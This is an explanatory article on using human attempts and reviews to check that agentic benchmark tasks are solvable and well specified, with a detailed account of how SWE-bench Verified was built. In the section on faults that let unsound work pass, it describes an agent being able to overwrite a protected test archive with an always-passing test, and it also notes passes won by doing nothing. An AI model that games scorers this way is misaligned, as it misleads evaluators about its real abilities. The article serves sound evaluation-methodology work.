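# Human test runs as a check that agentic benchmark tasks are solvable and well specified

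## What makes an agentic task solvable and well specified

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or operate a web browser over many steps. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of automatically scored tasks. An agentic task consists of instructions, an environment to act in, and a scorer, which is the program or set of tests that determines whether the result counts as a success. Some tasks in well-known benchmarks are faulty. For example, a file is missing, or the scorer checks for something the agent was never told about. One way to find such faults is a human test run, in which a person with the right skills attempts the task under the agent's conditions, ideally before any agent does.

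Faulty tasks matter because people act on benchmark scores. Developers quote the scores when they release models, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says the company uses them for deployment and safety decisions. Scores understate an agent's ability when it fails tasks nobody could pass, and overstate it when it passes tasks without doing the work.

### The parts of a task

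In a made-up coding task, the instructions read: "access.log lists requests to a web server, one per line, each with a status code. Write a script, count_errors.py, that takes the name of a log file and prints how many requests have a status code of 500 or higher." The environment is a container, an isolated software copy of a computer, with Python installed and one starting file, access.log. The agent reads the log, writes the script and perhaps tries it out. When the agent stops, the scorer runs two tests that are hidden from any agent or person doing the task. One runs the script on access.log and checks that the output is 212, the correct count. The other runs it on a different log that the agent never had. The agent succeeds if both tests pass.

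Many coding benchmarks draw their tasks from real software. In SWE-bench, the best known of them, the agent gets a report of a problem in an open-source program and the code from before the project fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests for each task. One set fails on the old code and passes once the fix is in. The other set passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the agent's changes haven't broken the rest of the program. The project's own fix serves as the reference solution, a known working answer also called a gold patch or oracle solution.

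Scorers usually check the state an agent leaves behind, regardless of what the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Three separate properties

A task is solvable if someone with the files, tools and time provided can reach the result its author wants. It is well specified if a competent person can work out what that result is from the instructions and the environment. It is fairly scored if the scorer passes all results that accomplish the task and no others. A well-specified task does not have to state every detail. OpenAI's auditors allow ambiguity that a programmer can resolve by studying the nearby code, and object only to requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.

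A task can have any two of these properties and lack the remaining one.

- **Not solvable.** Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ported more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and asked people to audit the hardest tasks. Four of these came from GAIA2, a benchmark with a simulated environment. In the ported version the software never triggered the simulated events that the scorer waits for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did.
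- **Not well specified.** One SWE-bench Verified task comes from a code change that fixed three flaws in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The hidden tests check all three fixes, and a programmer who knew of the three could make them. The task description mentions one.
- **Not fairly scored.** Another task there concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, and its description makes clear what the diagrams it draws should show. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears in the original fix and nowhere in the description. A correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error.

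*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of one of SWE-bench's successors, defines a valid task more compactly, as one where all solutions that satisfy the instruction pass and all others fail. Because this definition compares the scorer with the text, it treats the SymPy and Pylint tasks as having the same fault, although they need different repairs. A missing requirement can be added to the instructions. But if a test checks how the original programmer happened to write the code, stating the requirement would give the solution away, and Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. Read literally, their definition also counts an impossible task as valid if its scorer fails every solution, so solvability needs a separate check. For this, they confirmed that the reference solution passes on every task they kept.

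### Faults that make sound work fail

**A broken environment** prevents a task from being completed or scored correctly, for reasons unrelated to skill. In the log example, access.log might be missing. Dan and colleagues found a task whose container lacked a piece of security software, so the relevant test was skipped and the scorer counted the skip as a failure. Environments can also break over time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks, most of them on the open web, where agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. A person who tried those tasks on release day might have found nothing wrong.

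**Ambiguous instructions** have several reasonable readings, but the scorer accepts only one. If the instructions for the log task mentioned "errors" without a number, one programmer would count codes from 400 upwards and another only those from 500. Anthropic describes the same problem with file locations, where the task author asks for a script without saying where to put it and the tests check one particular place. In one of Dan and colleagues' cases, the instructions told the agent to fall back on the name of a folder. Two agent set-ups did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". In the most extreme cases, the instructions contradict the tests, which OpenAI lists separately as misleading prompts.

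**Overly strict tests** reject correct work over details that do not matter to the job. The Pylint task is one example. Shi and colleagues found a test that required exact log-message formats that were not in the instructions, and Anthropic reports a scorer that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

**An impossible task** can't be completed even when the environment works perfectly. The log task would be impossible if it required a count of errors by country but the log didn't record location. Anthropic gives the example of tasks that required agents to reproduce the results of random processes exactly.

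The names vary between sources. OpenAI's earlier reports call overly strict tests "narrow" and use "wide" for tests that check things the description leaves out, as in the SymPy task. The categories also overlap, so one auditor may classify an unstated file name as an ambiguity and another as an overly strict test.

### Faults that let unsound work pass

Low-coverage tests check too little. If the only test in the log example checked that the output for access.log was 212, a script that always prints 212 would pass. Dan and colleagues describe a task to build a new cache, a store for quick data retrieval. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a retrieval function that always reports failure and a storage function that does nothing both passed. This kind of fault may be widespread. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of 106 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE.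 In 36 of them, the reference solution still got full marks after one block of its changes was removed.

A shortcut lets an agent pass a task without doing it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The test files were in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. Overwriting files in such an archive doesn't require the password, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any task. A person who attempts the task honestly will pass whether or not the loophole exists, so human attempts are better suited to finding faults that make a proper attempt fail.

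### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues group these problems by which of two conditions they violate. Task validity means that a task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". Outcome validity means that the evaluation result correctly indicates whether the agent succeeded at the task. If both conditions hold, the scorer reports a pass exactly when the agent has the target capability.

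Task validity and outcome validity can each fail in two ways. Task validity fails when a capable agent cannot succeed because the task is impossible or the environment is broken, or when an incapable agent can succeed through a shortcut. Outcome validity fails when overly strict tests fail a correct solution or low-coverage tests pass an incorrect one.

Ambiguous instructions can fall under either task validity or outcome validity. When a capable agent follows a reasonable reading that the task author didn't intend and is marked as failing, the task is at fault if success means doing what the author had in mind, but the scorer is wrong if success means satisfying the text. Zhu and colleagues' checklist reflects this overlap by putting stating the required software versions under task validity and stating the required answer format under outcome validity.

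### What faults do to a score

Suppose that a share b of a benchmark's tasks can never produce a pass, and that an agent would pass a share p of them all if every task were sound. If the faulty tasks are otherwise no harder or easier than the rest, then

observed score = (1 − b) × p.

If 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, no agent can score above 70%, and an agent that solves 90% of the solvable tasks scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Differences between agents shrink by the same factor, so two agents that solve 90% and 80% of the solvable tasks score 63% and 56%.

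The damage is easy to overlook while agents are weak. At a true score of 20%, the agent in this example fails 86 tasks in 100, and the 30 impossible ones make up about a third of its failures. At a true score of 90%, it fails 37, and the impossible tasks make up four fifths of them. Dan and colleagues found that, in practice, problems with the tasks caused a growing share of the remaining failures as agents improved.

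Tasks that pass any submission can hide this loss. If they make up a further share w of the benchmark, the observed score becomes (1 − b − w) × p + w. With b at 30% and w at 10%, an agent with a true score of 90% gets 64%, while one with a true score of 10% gets 16%. Because the benchmark overstates low scores and understates high ones, its average score may look normal.

Real faults are often less severe than this, since an agent may guess the name that an overly strict test requires, but they can still have a large effect on scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. After a researcher found rigid scoring, ambiguous instructions and irreproducible tasks, the company fixed the faults, gave the agent a less restrictive set-up, and measured 95%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the repairs alone.

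A low pass rate also doesn't show whether a task is hard or faulty. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) studied the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work. Among the proposed tasks that its maintainers rejected, those with ambiguous instructions had a mean pass rate of 17%, and those with broken or erratic set-ups had one of 18%. Tasks that may be truly hard have pass rates in the same range.

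Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also examined 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed. The reference solution failed in 14 of them, infrastructure failures dominated in 8, and 4 could be passed only by cheating the scorer. Another 21 had too little evidence to tell whether they were solvable, and the remaining 78 were plausible hard tasks. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a zero pass rate over many trials most often means a broken task. The Terminal-Bench results only partly support that rule, but the 78 could still include tasks with ambiguous instructions or overly strict tests, which a working reference solution does not reveal.

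### Gaps that are there on purpose

Some benchmarks deliberately withhold information because they test whether the agent notices the gap or asks about it. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete, and the other six blur or remove the goal, the context or the constraints. In the complete version of a file task, the agent must count the lines in a text file and submit the number. In the version with a blurred goal, the instruction is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal names the file but contains no request. The scorer checks for the line count in all three.

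Across five models and four agent set-ups, the average success rate was 76.5% when the task was fully specified, 25.0% when the goal was vague and 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the job in 77.5% of runs, but no run counted as a success because every finished run broke a restriction the agent had not been given.

In an ordinary benchmark, these tasks would count as underspecified. Here the researchers know what is missing, keep the complete version for comparison, and study how agents behave when information is missing. The success rates need careful interpretation because agents that asked for clarification got no reply, so a sensible question usually ended in a failed run. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success on the missing-goal tasks from 12.5% to 36.6%, if agents then did as well as on the complete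 versions. How often agents ask is therefore a better measure than success rate of whether they notice the gap. *LHAW* (2026) similarly removes information about goals, constraints, inputs or context in a controlled way, but uses longer tasks.

Human testers should therefore check the complete version for solvability. If a person fails the version with no goal, that does not show a fault in the task.

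### Attempting a task and reviewing it

"Human validation" can refer to quite different activities, and they expose different faults.

| Check | What the person sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Human attempt | The agent's instructions and environment, without the hidden tests | The person tries to complete the task, and the agent's scorer judges the result |
| Quality-assurance run | The same | The person tries to complete the task under looser conditions and reports faults |
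| Human review | The instructions, the tests and often the reference solution | The person judges the task without trying to complete it |
| Reference solution | Everything, since its author wrote the task or the original fix | The scorer runs on an answer already known to work |

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, sets rules for quality-assurance runs in *Quality Assurance*, its guide for task authors. The tester must not be the task's author and must know nothing about the solution beyond what is in the prompt. Testers may use AI tools, take breaks and spread the work over several days. For very long tasks, METR accepts an "expedited" run that is close to a review, in which the tester explores the environment, outlines an approach and may get hints or partial solutions.

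METR's baseliners, professionals paid to attempt tasks under standard conditions, follow stricter rules. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they work in the same environment as the agents, with screen and audio recording, and earn bonuses for success and speed. METR used the length of quality-assurance runs only to make rough estimates for tasks without a successful baseline.

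In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers per task reviewed the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, then assigned a label and a severity. The human screening behind SWE-bench Verified was also a review. Dan and colleagues added an attempt at the task. After one engineer had repaired an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote code from the new text. They went ahead with the repair only if that code passed the hidden tests.

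The Pylint task shows why the difference matters. Its reference solution passes because it contains the function name that the tests import. As Lue Chee Lip and colleagues note, a passing reference solution shows that the scorer accepts one route, but not whether it would accept other valid ones. Anthropic writes that a reference solution proves both that the task is solvable and that the scorer is correctly configured, and the second claim is therefore too strong. A reviewer can catch the fault by comparing the description with the test file, while someone attempting the task would probably choose another name and fail. Attempting the task is a better way to find a missing software package, which a reviewer who only reads may never notice but a person working in the container will discover as soon as they need it.

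## What a successful or failed human attempt shows about a task

One genuine pass by a person shows that a task is possible, while repeated failures only make it more likely that the task is impossible. Neither result settles whether the instructions are clear.

### The argument from success

The reasoning from a pass to a solvable task rests on four premises:

1. The tester was fresh, meaning that they knew nothing about this particular task beyond the agent's instructions.
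2. The tester had the same files, tools and limits as the agent.
3. The agent's own scorer passed the tester's work, and the work really did the job.
4. The task has not changed since.

If all four hold, someone can do the task as given.

One person's success is enough to show that a task is solvable, so the number of people who try it matters. *H-ARC* (2024) studied human performance on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles for testing AI. About ten randomly assigned online participants attempted each puzzle, with three tries each. Of the puzzles, 98.8% were solved by at least one participant and over 90% by at least three. A smaller panel would have left more puzzles unsolved. For example, if each tester had a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, one tester would leave 80% of such puzzles unsolved and ten would leave 11%.

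A task's author is a poor choice to test it, because the author already knows what the instructions are meant to say. In the log example, the author would count status codes from 500 upwards even if the instructions left out that number. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises against using any member of the research team, because team members have systematic biases about how to carry out the task. A tester recruited by the author may not be fully independent either. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes an arrangement in which the contributor had to find and manage a playtester, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. That incentive affects time estimates more than passes, but close contact also makes it easy for the contributor to let slip a detail that is missing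 from the instructions.

Testers should have no prior knowledge of the task, but they can still be experts in its field. METR's baseliners have relevant professional skills, and a failure by someone without such skills would show little about the task. A Python programmer's pass on the Pylint task would be informative, but a Pylint maintainer who remembered the original fix might supply the function name without noticing that the task doesn't state it.

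AI models are often not fresh in this sense, so a pass by another model is weaker evidence than a pass by a fresh person. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, with all search tools switched off, correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp in at least one of four tries. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model's success on those questions doesn't show that a search would find the answers.

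A human pass can also be weaker evidence that an agent could solve the task if the human had different tools or information. METR allows hints in its expedited runs, and a pass after a hint shows that a solution exists, but the agent may not have enough information to find it. In *RoboWits* (2026), a benchmark of creative problem-solving for robots, three independent annotators attempted 60 tasks by remote control in a simulator, with two minutes per trial. They could mark a task as unsolvable, but they solved all 60. The tasks can therefore be solved with the simulated objects, although an AI system might not get everything it needs through its own sensors and controls.

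*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents with emotional users, matched the human's conditions more closely to the agent's. A person took the agent's place, made the tool calls, and completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial. Choosing from these tasks is a sensible use of scarce human time, since a legitimate pass by an agent is already some evidence that a task is solvable. For the benchmark as a whole, the paper relied on human review, which found that 101 of the 580 tasks needed correction.

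When people solve every task in a sample, this is only limited evidence that the remaining tasks are solvable. If 60 randomly chosen tasks are all solvable, almost 5% of the whole collection could still be unsolvable, at 95% confidence. The RoboWits sample contained 15 tasks of each of four types, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 18% for any single type.

### Corrected scores and changed tasks

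A researcher sometimes overrules the scorer when it rejects a tester's work. Anthropic reports a fault in METR's tasks that could lead to this. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the scorer required agents to exceed it. A tester who reached exactly that score would fail, and a researcher could reasonably change the result to a pass. The corrected result would show that a person can complete the task as written, but also that an agent doing the same thing would get no credit, so the task needs repair before anyone counts it as passable.

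The scorer can also pass attempts it should fail. In τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scorer counted an unchanged database as success, so an agent that did nothing passed, and a human tester who gave up immediately would have passed too. Someone therefore needs to check the attempts that pass as well as those that fail.

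A pass also loses value when the task changes. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, which lowered the measured score of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. Tasks are also changed deliberately. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its suite and updated 53, and 40 of the updated tasks got a new definition. An earlier pass on one of those 40 applies to the old definition, so someone has to check whether it still holds for the new one.

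### Why one pass does not prove good specification

Suppose the instructions have two equally reasonable readings and the scorer accepts only one. A capable tester who settles on one reading without noticing the other has a 50% chance of passing. If only one person tests the task and passes, the task looks fine. Three independent testers would all pass only one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so using three would usually reveal the problem.

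Uneven ambiguities are harder to detect. The figures below are illustrative and assume that everyone who picks the accepted reading passes.

| Share of people who pick the accepted reading | One tester passes | Three testers all pass | Ten testers all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% |

If four in five people read ambiguous instructions as the author did, then about half the time all three of three testers will read them that way and miss the ambiguity. An ambiguity that misleads so few people also distorts benchmark results less, at least if agents read instructions roughly as people do.

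A tester can pass a task without following its instructions. In the METR tasks that Anthropic describes, a tester who ignored the target and aimed for the highest score would have passed, while one who kept to the target would have failed. Models that disregarded the stated goal also did better. It therefore helps to ask testers what they assumed and whether they considered another reading of the instructions. The RoboWits annotators, for example, filled in a questionnaire after each task about whether it had shortcuts, whether the intended solution was feasible and whether the difficulty rating was right.

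Under Anthropic's standard for a good task, two experts in the field should independently reach the same pass/fail verdict and be able to pass the task themselves. Having experts attempt the task tests only whether they can pass it. To test whether they agree on the verdict, they have to judge the same piece of work.

### Re-judging rejected work by hand

A scorer may reject a submission because the work is wrong, because otherwise correct work lacks a required detail that wasn't in the instructions, or because the work follows a reasonable reading that the task's author didn't foresee. The automatic score is the same in all three cases, so someone has to examine the work to tell them apart. Anthropic recommends reading the records of agents' failed runs for the same reason.

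In a careful re-judging, the judge would first see only the instructions and the submission, because seeing the hidden tests might make their unstated details seem obvious. After reaching a verdict, the judge can look up which test failed and why. A second judge helps with borderline cases. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of web-search questions, used two experts to check the quality of its data. They judged each question independently and discussed any disagreement.

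A single rejected submission that satisfies the instructions proves that the scorer is faulty, because it should accept all correct work. Failures are harder to interpret when the tester's work is wrong or unfinished.

### How much a failure proves

People can fail a sound task because they run out of time, get tired, lack one piece of knowledge or lose interest. METR (2026) left failed attempts out of its time estimates because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses a related distinction between performance, what someone does on a test, and competence, what they are able to do. The way a test is run can keep people from showing their competence.

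Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a failure should count. Let b be the probability, before anyone tries, that the task is impossible, and let s be the chance that a tester passes if the task is sound. An impossible task produces n failures in n attempts with certainty. A sound task produces them with probability (1 − s)^n if the attempts are independent. After n failures, the probability that the task is impossible is therefore

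b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s)^n).

The following figures illustrate the formula with b at 20%.

| Failures in a row | Testers pass 60% of sound tasks | Testers pass 20% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 24% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 33% |

Each failure multiplies the odds that the task is impossible by 1 / (1 − s), where s is the share of sound tasks that testers pass. This factor is 2.5 when testers pass 60% of sound tasks but only 1.25 when they pass 20%. At a 20% pass rate, it takes 12 or 13 failures in a row to raise the odds as much as three failures do at 60%. The resulting probability also depends on how many tasks are impossible to begin with. If only 5% are, three failures by the stronger testers raise the probability that a task is impossible to 45%.

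Low human pass rates are realistic for hard benchmarks. LiveBrowseComp screened and trained its question writers by having each attempt ten BrowseComp questions using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and two correct answers were enough to qualify. Yet two models in the same study, given search tools, answered about 70% and 73% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries. Some of those answers came from memory, but one qualified person's failure still doesn't show that a question is unanswerable.

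### When attempts are not independent

The formula counts each failure as new evidence, and the calculation for two readings assumes that testers choose their readings independently. Neither assumption holds if the testers think alike. For example, three web engineers might all take "errors" to mean codes from 500 upwards because that is the habit in their workplace. If the scorer used the same range, all three would pass and the ambiguity would stay hidden. If the scorer counted codes from 400 upwards, they would all fail for the same reason, so their failures would not be three independent pieces of evidence.

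*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, gives evidence that working separately doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. It studied a method that aims to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and then using the majority output. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. The programs decided whether radar signals showed a threat that justified launching an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on the same million test cases.

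Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 test cases. This happened on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer's precision is limited. Some forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation.

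Knight and Leveson did not think that ambiguity in the specification had caused the shared faults, because an earlier project had exposed the specification's problems. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and it concerns errors inside finished software rather than people failing whole tasks. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

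Repeated failures are weaker evidence that a task is impossible when testers share the same weaknesses. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that one sound task in ten defeats every available tester because it requires knowledge none of them has, and that each tester passes two thirds of the other sound tasks. The overall pass rate on sound tasks is still 60%, so one failure still gives a 38% probability that the task is impossible. But three failures now give 65% instead of 80%, and the probability never rises above 71%, however many testers fail. Adding testers with different training would help more than adding testers of the same kind.

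Shared equipment can also cause several attempts to fail for the same reason. Anthropic notes that trials are not independent if they fail because of the same limit in the environment, such as too little memory. When this happens in a human test run, the testers have found a real fault if the agent faces the same limit, but if only their own machines were short of memory, their failures are not evidence about the task.

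Cost usually keeps the number of human attempts small. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, two human baselines per task for 50 tasks that take 32 hours each would require over 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### What happens when developers drop every task that people fail

Keeping only the tasks that a human has passed removes every impossible task, if the passes are genuine. It also removes sound tasks, most often hard ones.

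Suppose a benchmark has 100 draft tasks, of which 20 are impossible, 40 are easy and 40 are hard. A human tester passes an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. If one person attempts each task and the developers discard every task that person fails, they lose on average all 20 impossible tasks, 4 easy ones and 28 hard ones. Most of the discarded tasks were therefore solvable, and the share of hard tasks among the solvable ones falls from half to a quarter.

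An agent that solves 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, whether or not the human tester passed them, has a true score of 65% on the sound tasks. It would score 52% on the original 100 tasks and 77.5% on the filtered set, so filtering replaces a 13-point understatement with a 12.5-point overstatement. If three people attempt each task and one pass is enough to keep it, the agent scores about 70%, which is closer but still too high. The tester's score on the filtered set is 100% by construction, so it can't serve as a human baseline.

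Cowley and colleagues suggest that researchers can leave out items that are too difficult or frustrating for human participants, because people who lose interest produce poor data. That is reasonable in a psychology experiment, but it could remove the most important tasks from a benchmark for advanced agents. LiveBrowseComp instead removes easy questions. Three people attempt each question, and the developers discard it if anyone finds the answer within 30 minutes. The remaining questions have no successful human attempt to show that they can be answered, so reviewers trace the chain of web pages that leads to each answer.

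Ignoring failed attempts also affects estimates of how long tasks take. The HCAST contributor points out that if attempts mostly stop at eight hours and only successful ones count, a task that takes 1 to 10 hours will look about as long as one that takes 1 to 100 hours.

When human testers fail to solve a task, a good policy is to leave open whether it is solvable and well specified. Developers can grade the failed work again, bring in a tester with different skills, or run a reference solution. If doubt remains, they can keep the task in a separate group and publish scores with and without that group.

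### What developers should report

Readers can't apply any of these checks without knowing how the attempts were carried out. Cowley and colleagues found that well-known comparisons between people and AI systems often left out the number of participants, how they were recruited, how much their results varied or exactly what they had to do. One claim that an image classifier had beaten human performance relied on a single annotator.

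In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, much of which they think applies in other fields. Under this standard, developers who report a human baseline should describe the participants and their recruitment, give their results, and explain how the human test differed from the AI test and how they elicited the human performance. Those without one should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable differences.

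Six evaluators took part in EvoBrowseComp's human baseline. All were fluent in English and Chinese, held a master's degree or doctorate, and had a background in language technology. None had seen the questions before. Two experts judged the answers, and the researchers marked a question as given up if it remained unsolved after two hours.

Both sets of guidelines are mainly for comparing people with AI systems. When human runs are used to check the tasks, readers also need the results for each task, including abandoned attempts, with the date and the task version. They need the scorer's verdict and any manual verdict separately, and a note of any hints or extra tools. "Humans solved 90% of the tasks" doesn't show whether the other 10% are hard or impossible, or how many people tried them.

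## SWE-bench Verified: how human review removed 68% of sampled issues

The best-known human check of an agentic benchmark was done entirely by reading. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, discarded 68.3% of them, and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, which its safety policy treats as a risk, and had found during testing that some tasks looked very hard or impossible to solve.

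### From a resolved issue to a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features in issues. A programmer can respond with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that were merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

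Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the reference solution. They then ran the tests on the old code, applied the reference solution and ran them again. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second became the FAIL_TO_PASS set, and those that passed both times became the PASS_TO_PASS set. A submission has to pass both sets. After dropping candidates that would not install or run, or that had no FAIL_TO_PASS test, they had 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the reference solution changes 33 of them.

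Even when the reference solution passes the tests, a programmer may not be able to work out an acceptable change from the issue. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated one such case, writing that a task may be impossible "even for human developers" if a test calls a new function by the name the original programmer chose. They therefore removed tasks whose tests caused import or attribute errors on the old code, which usually indicate a missing name. This did not remove the Pylint task, whose tests import get_annotation. The filter also could not detect tests that require a particular message or return value, because these fail on the old code without such errors.

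Issues make poor specifications because people write them to start a conversation with maintainers who know the code, can ask questions, and will decide what to do. The maintainers often decide later, in the comments or the pull request discussion, and the tests reflect that decision, but the agent sees only the original message. The tests have a similar limitation, as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out. Programmers wrote most of them to confirm that one particular fix works, which was all the project needed.

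### One unfair task and one sound one

OpenAI's main example of a faulty task is scikit-learn-14520, from a machine-learning library. A user noticed that TfidfVectorizer, a tool that turns text into numbers, accepts a setting called "copy" that has no effect. The issue contains this observation, two links to the relevant lines of code, and the question "Is there anything I am missing?"

A programmer could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, or document that it has no effect. The maintainers decided to deprecate it, so the library still accepts the setting but warns users that it will be removed. The hidden test passes only if using the setting triggers a deprecation warning with a particular text, including the versions in which the deprecation began and support will end. The issue doesn't mention a warning or any version number. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*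 (2024), the maintainers settled on the wording while discussing the pull request, which the agent cannot see. An agent that guessed it should deprecate the setting would still almost certainly fail.

This task needs two repairs. The issue should ask for a deprecation warning, because a programmer who made the setting work instead would fail the test. The test should also accept any deprecation warning, so that the agent doesn't have to guess the wording.

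OpenAI contrasts this with a task from SymPy, the mathematics library. The issue shows that the call kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") crashes because the function uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test makes the same call and checks that the result is 2*x/(x-1), which any sensible fix produces.

### What the reviewers saw and did

OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test prospective reviewers. Every reviewer had to pass and received detailed feedback during training. The 93 reviewers were experienced in Python but did not necessarily know the 12 projects, so they had time to get to know the code. Three reviewers separately labelled each of the 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, for a total of 5,097 reviews. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per review.

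OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out the procedure. Reviewers first looked through the pull request and the relevant code. They then read the issue, without following external links or reading the discussion below it, and rated how well specified it was. Next they studied the reference solution and the new tests, and rated whether the tests would accept all reasonable solutions. They had to explain both ratings in at least 100 characters each.

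| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation | Most correct solutions pass, but some unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | The text is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | The request is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

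OpenAI treated labels 2 and 3 as severe. The instructions use the scikit-learn task as an example of a 2 for the issue text and a 3 for the tests. The SymPy task received a 0 for both.

Reviewers also estimated how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the code would need to solve the problem. If the issue was too ambiguous, they were to assume that someone had clarified the goal. They also reported any other major problem and rated their confidence in their answers.

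Some reviewers may have been too lenient because they saw the pull request before rating the issue, and knowing the solution can make a vague description look clear. Reviewers were told to imagine an engineer who had only the issue and the code, but it is hard to disregard a solution after just reading it.

The procedure was also better at finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. Under the heading "False Negatives", reviewers judged whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. They could also report tests that were too broad or easy to cheat, but no question directly addressed whether a wrong solution could pass. In the SymPy task, for example, the line added to the tests checks only the expression quoted in the issue, so a fix that worked only for that expression could pass.

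Separately from the human review, OpenAI addressed environments that made tests fail whatever the agent did. It worked with SWE-bench's creators to build a new scoring system that runs each task in a container. Some tasks may still not run reliably on every machine. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes evaluations that use only the 484 of 500 tasks that the group has validated on its own machines.

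### From 1,699 tasks to 500

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issue text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, about 1,160, for these or other major problems. The two flagged shares add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of the tasks (99.4 − 68.3) had both flags. At most 7.2% (68.3 − 61.1) had a flagged issue but no flagged tests, so reviewing the tests alone would have removed most of the same tasks.

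About 539 tasks remained. OpenAI included as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour, then chose randomly from the others to reach 500. The final set has 196 tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 259 at between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 at over an hour.

Long tasks passed the review much less often than shorter ones. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the sample, about 377 tasks, would take an hour or more. If the final set includes every long task that passed the review, as the selection procedure implies, only 12% of long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of shorter ones.

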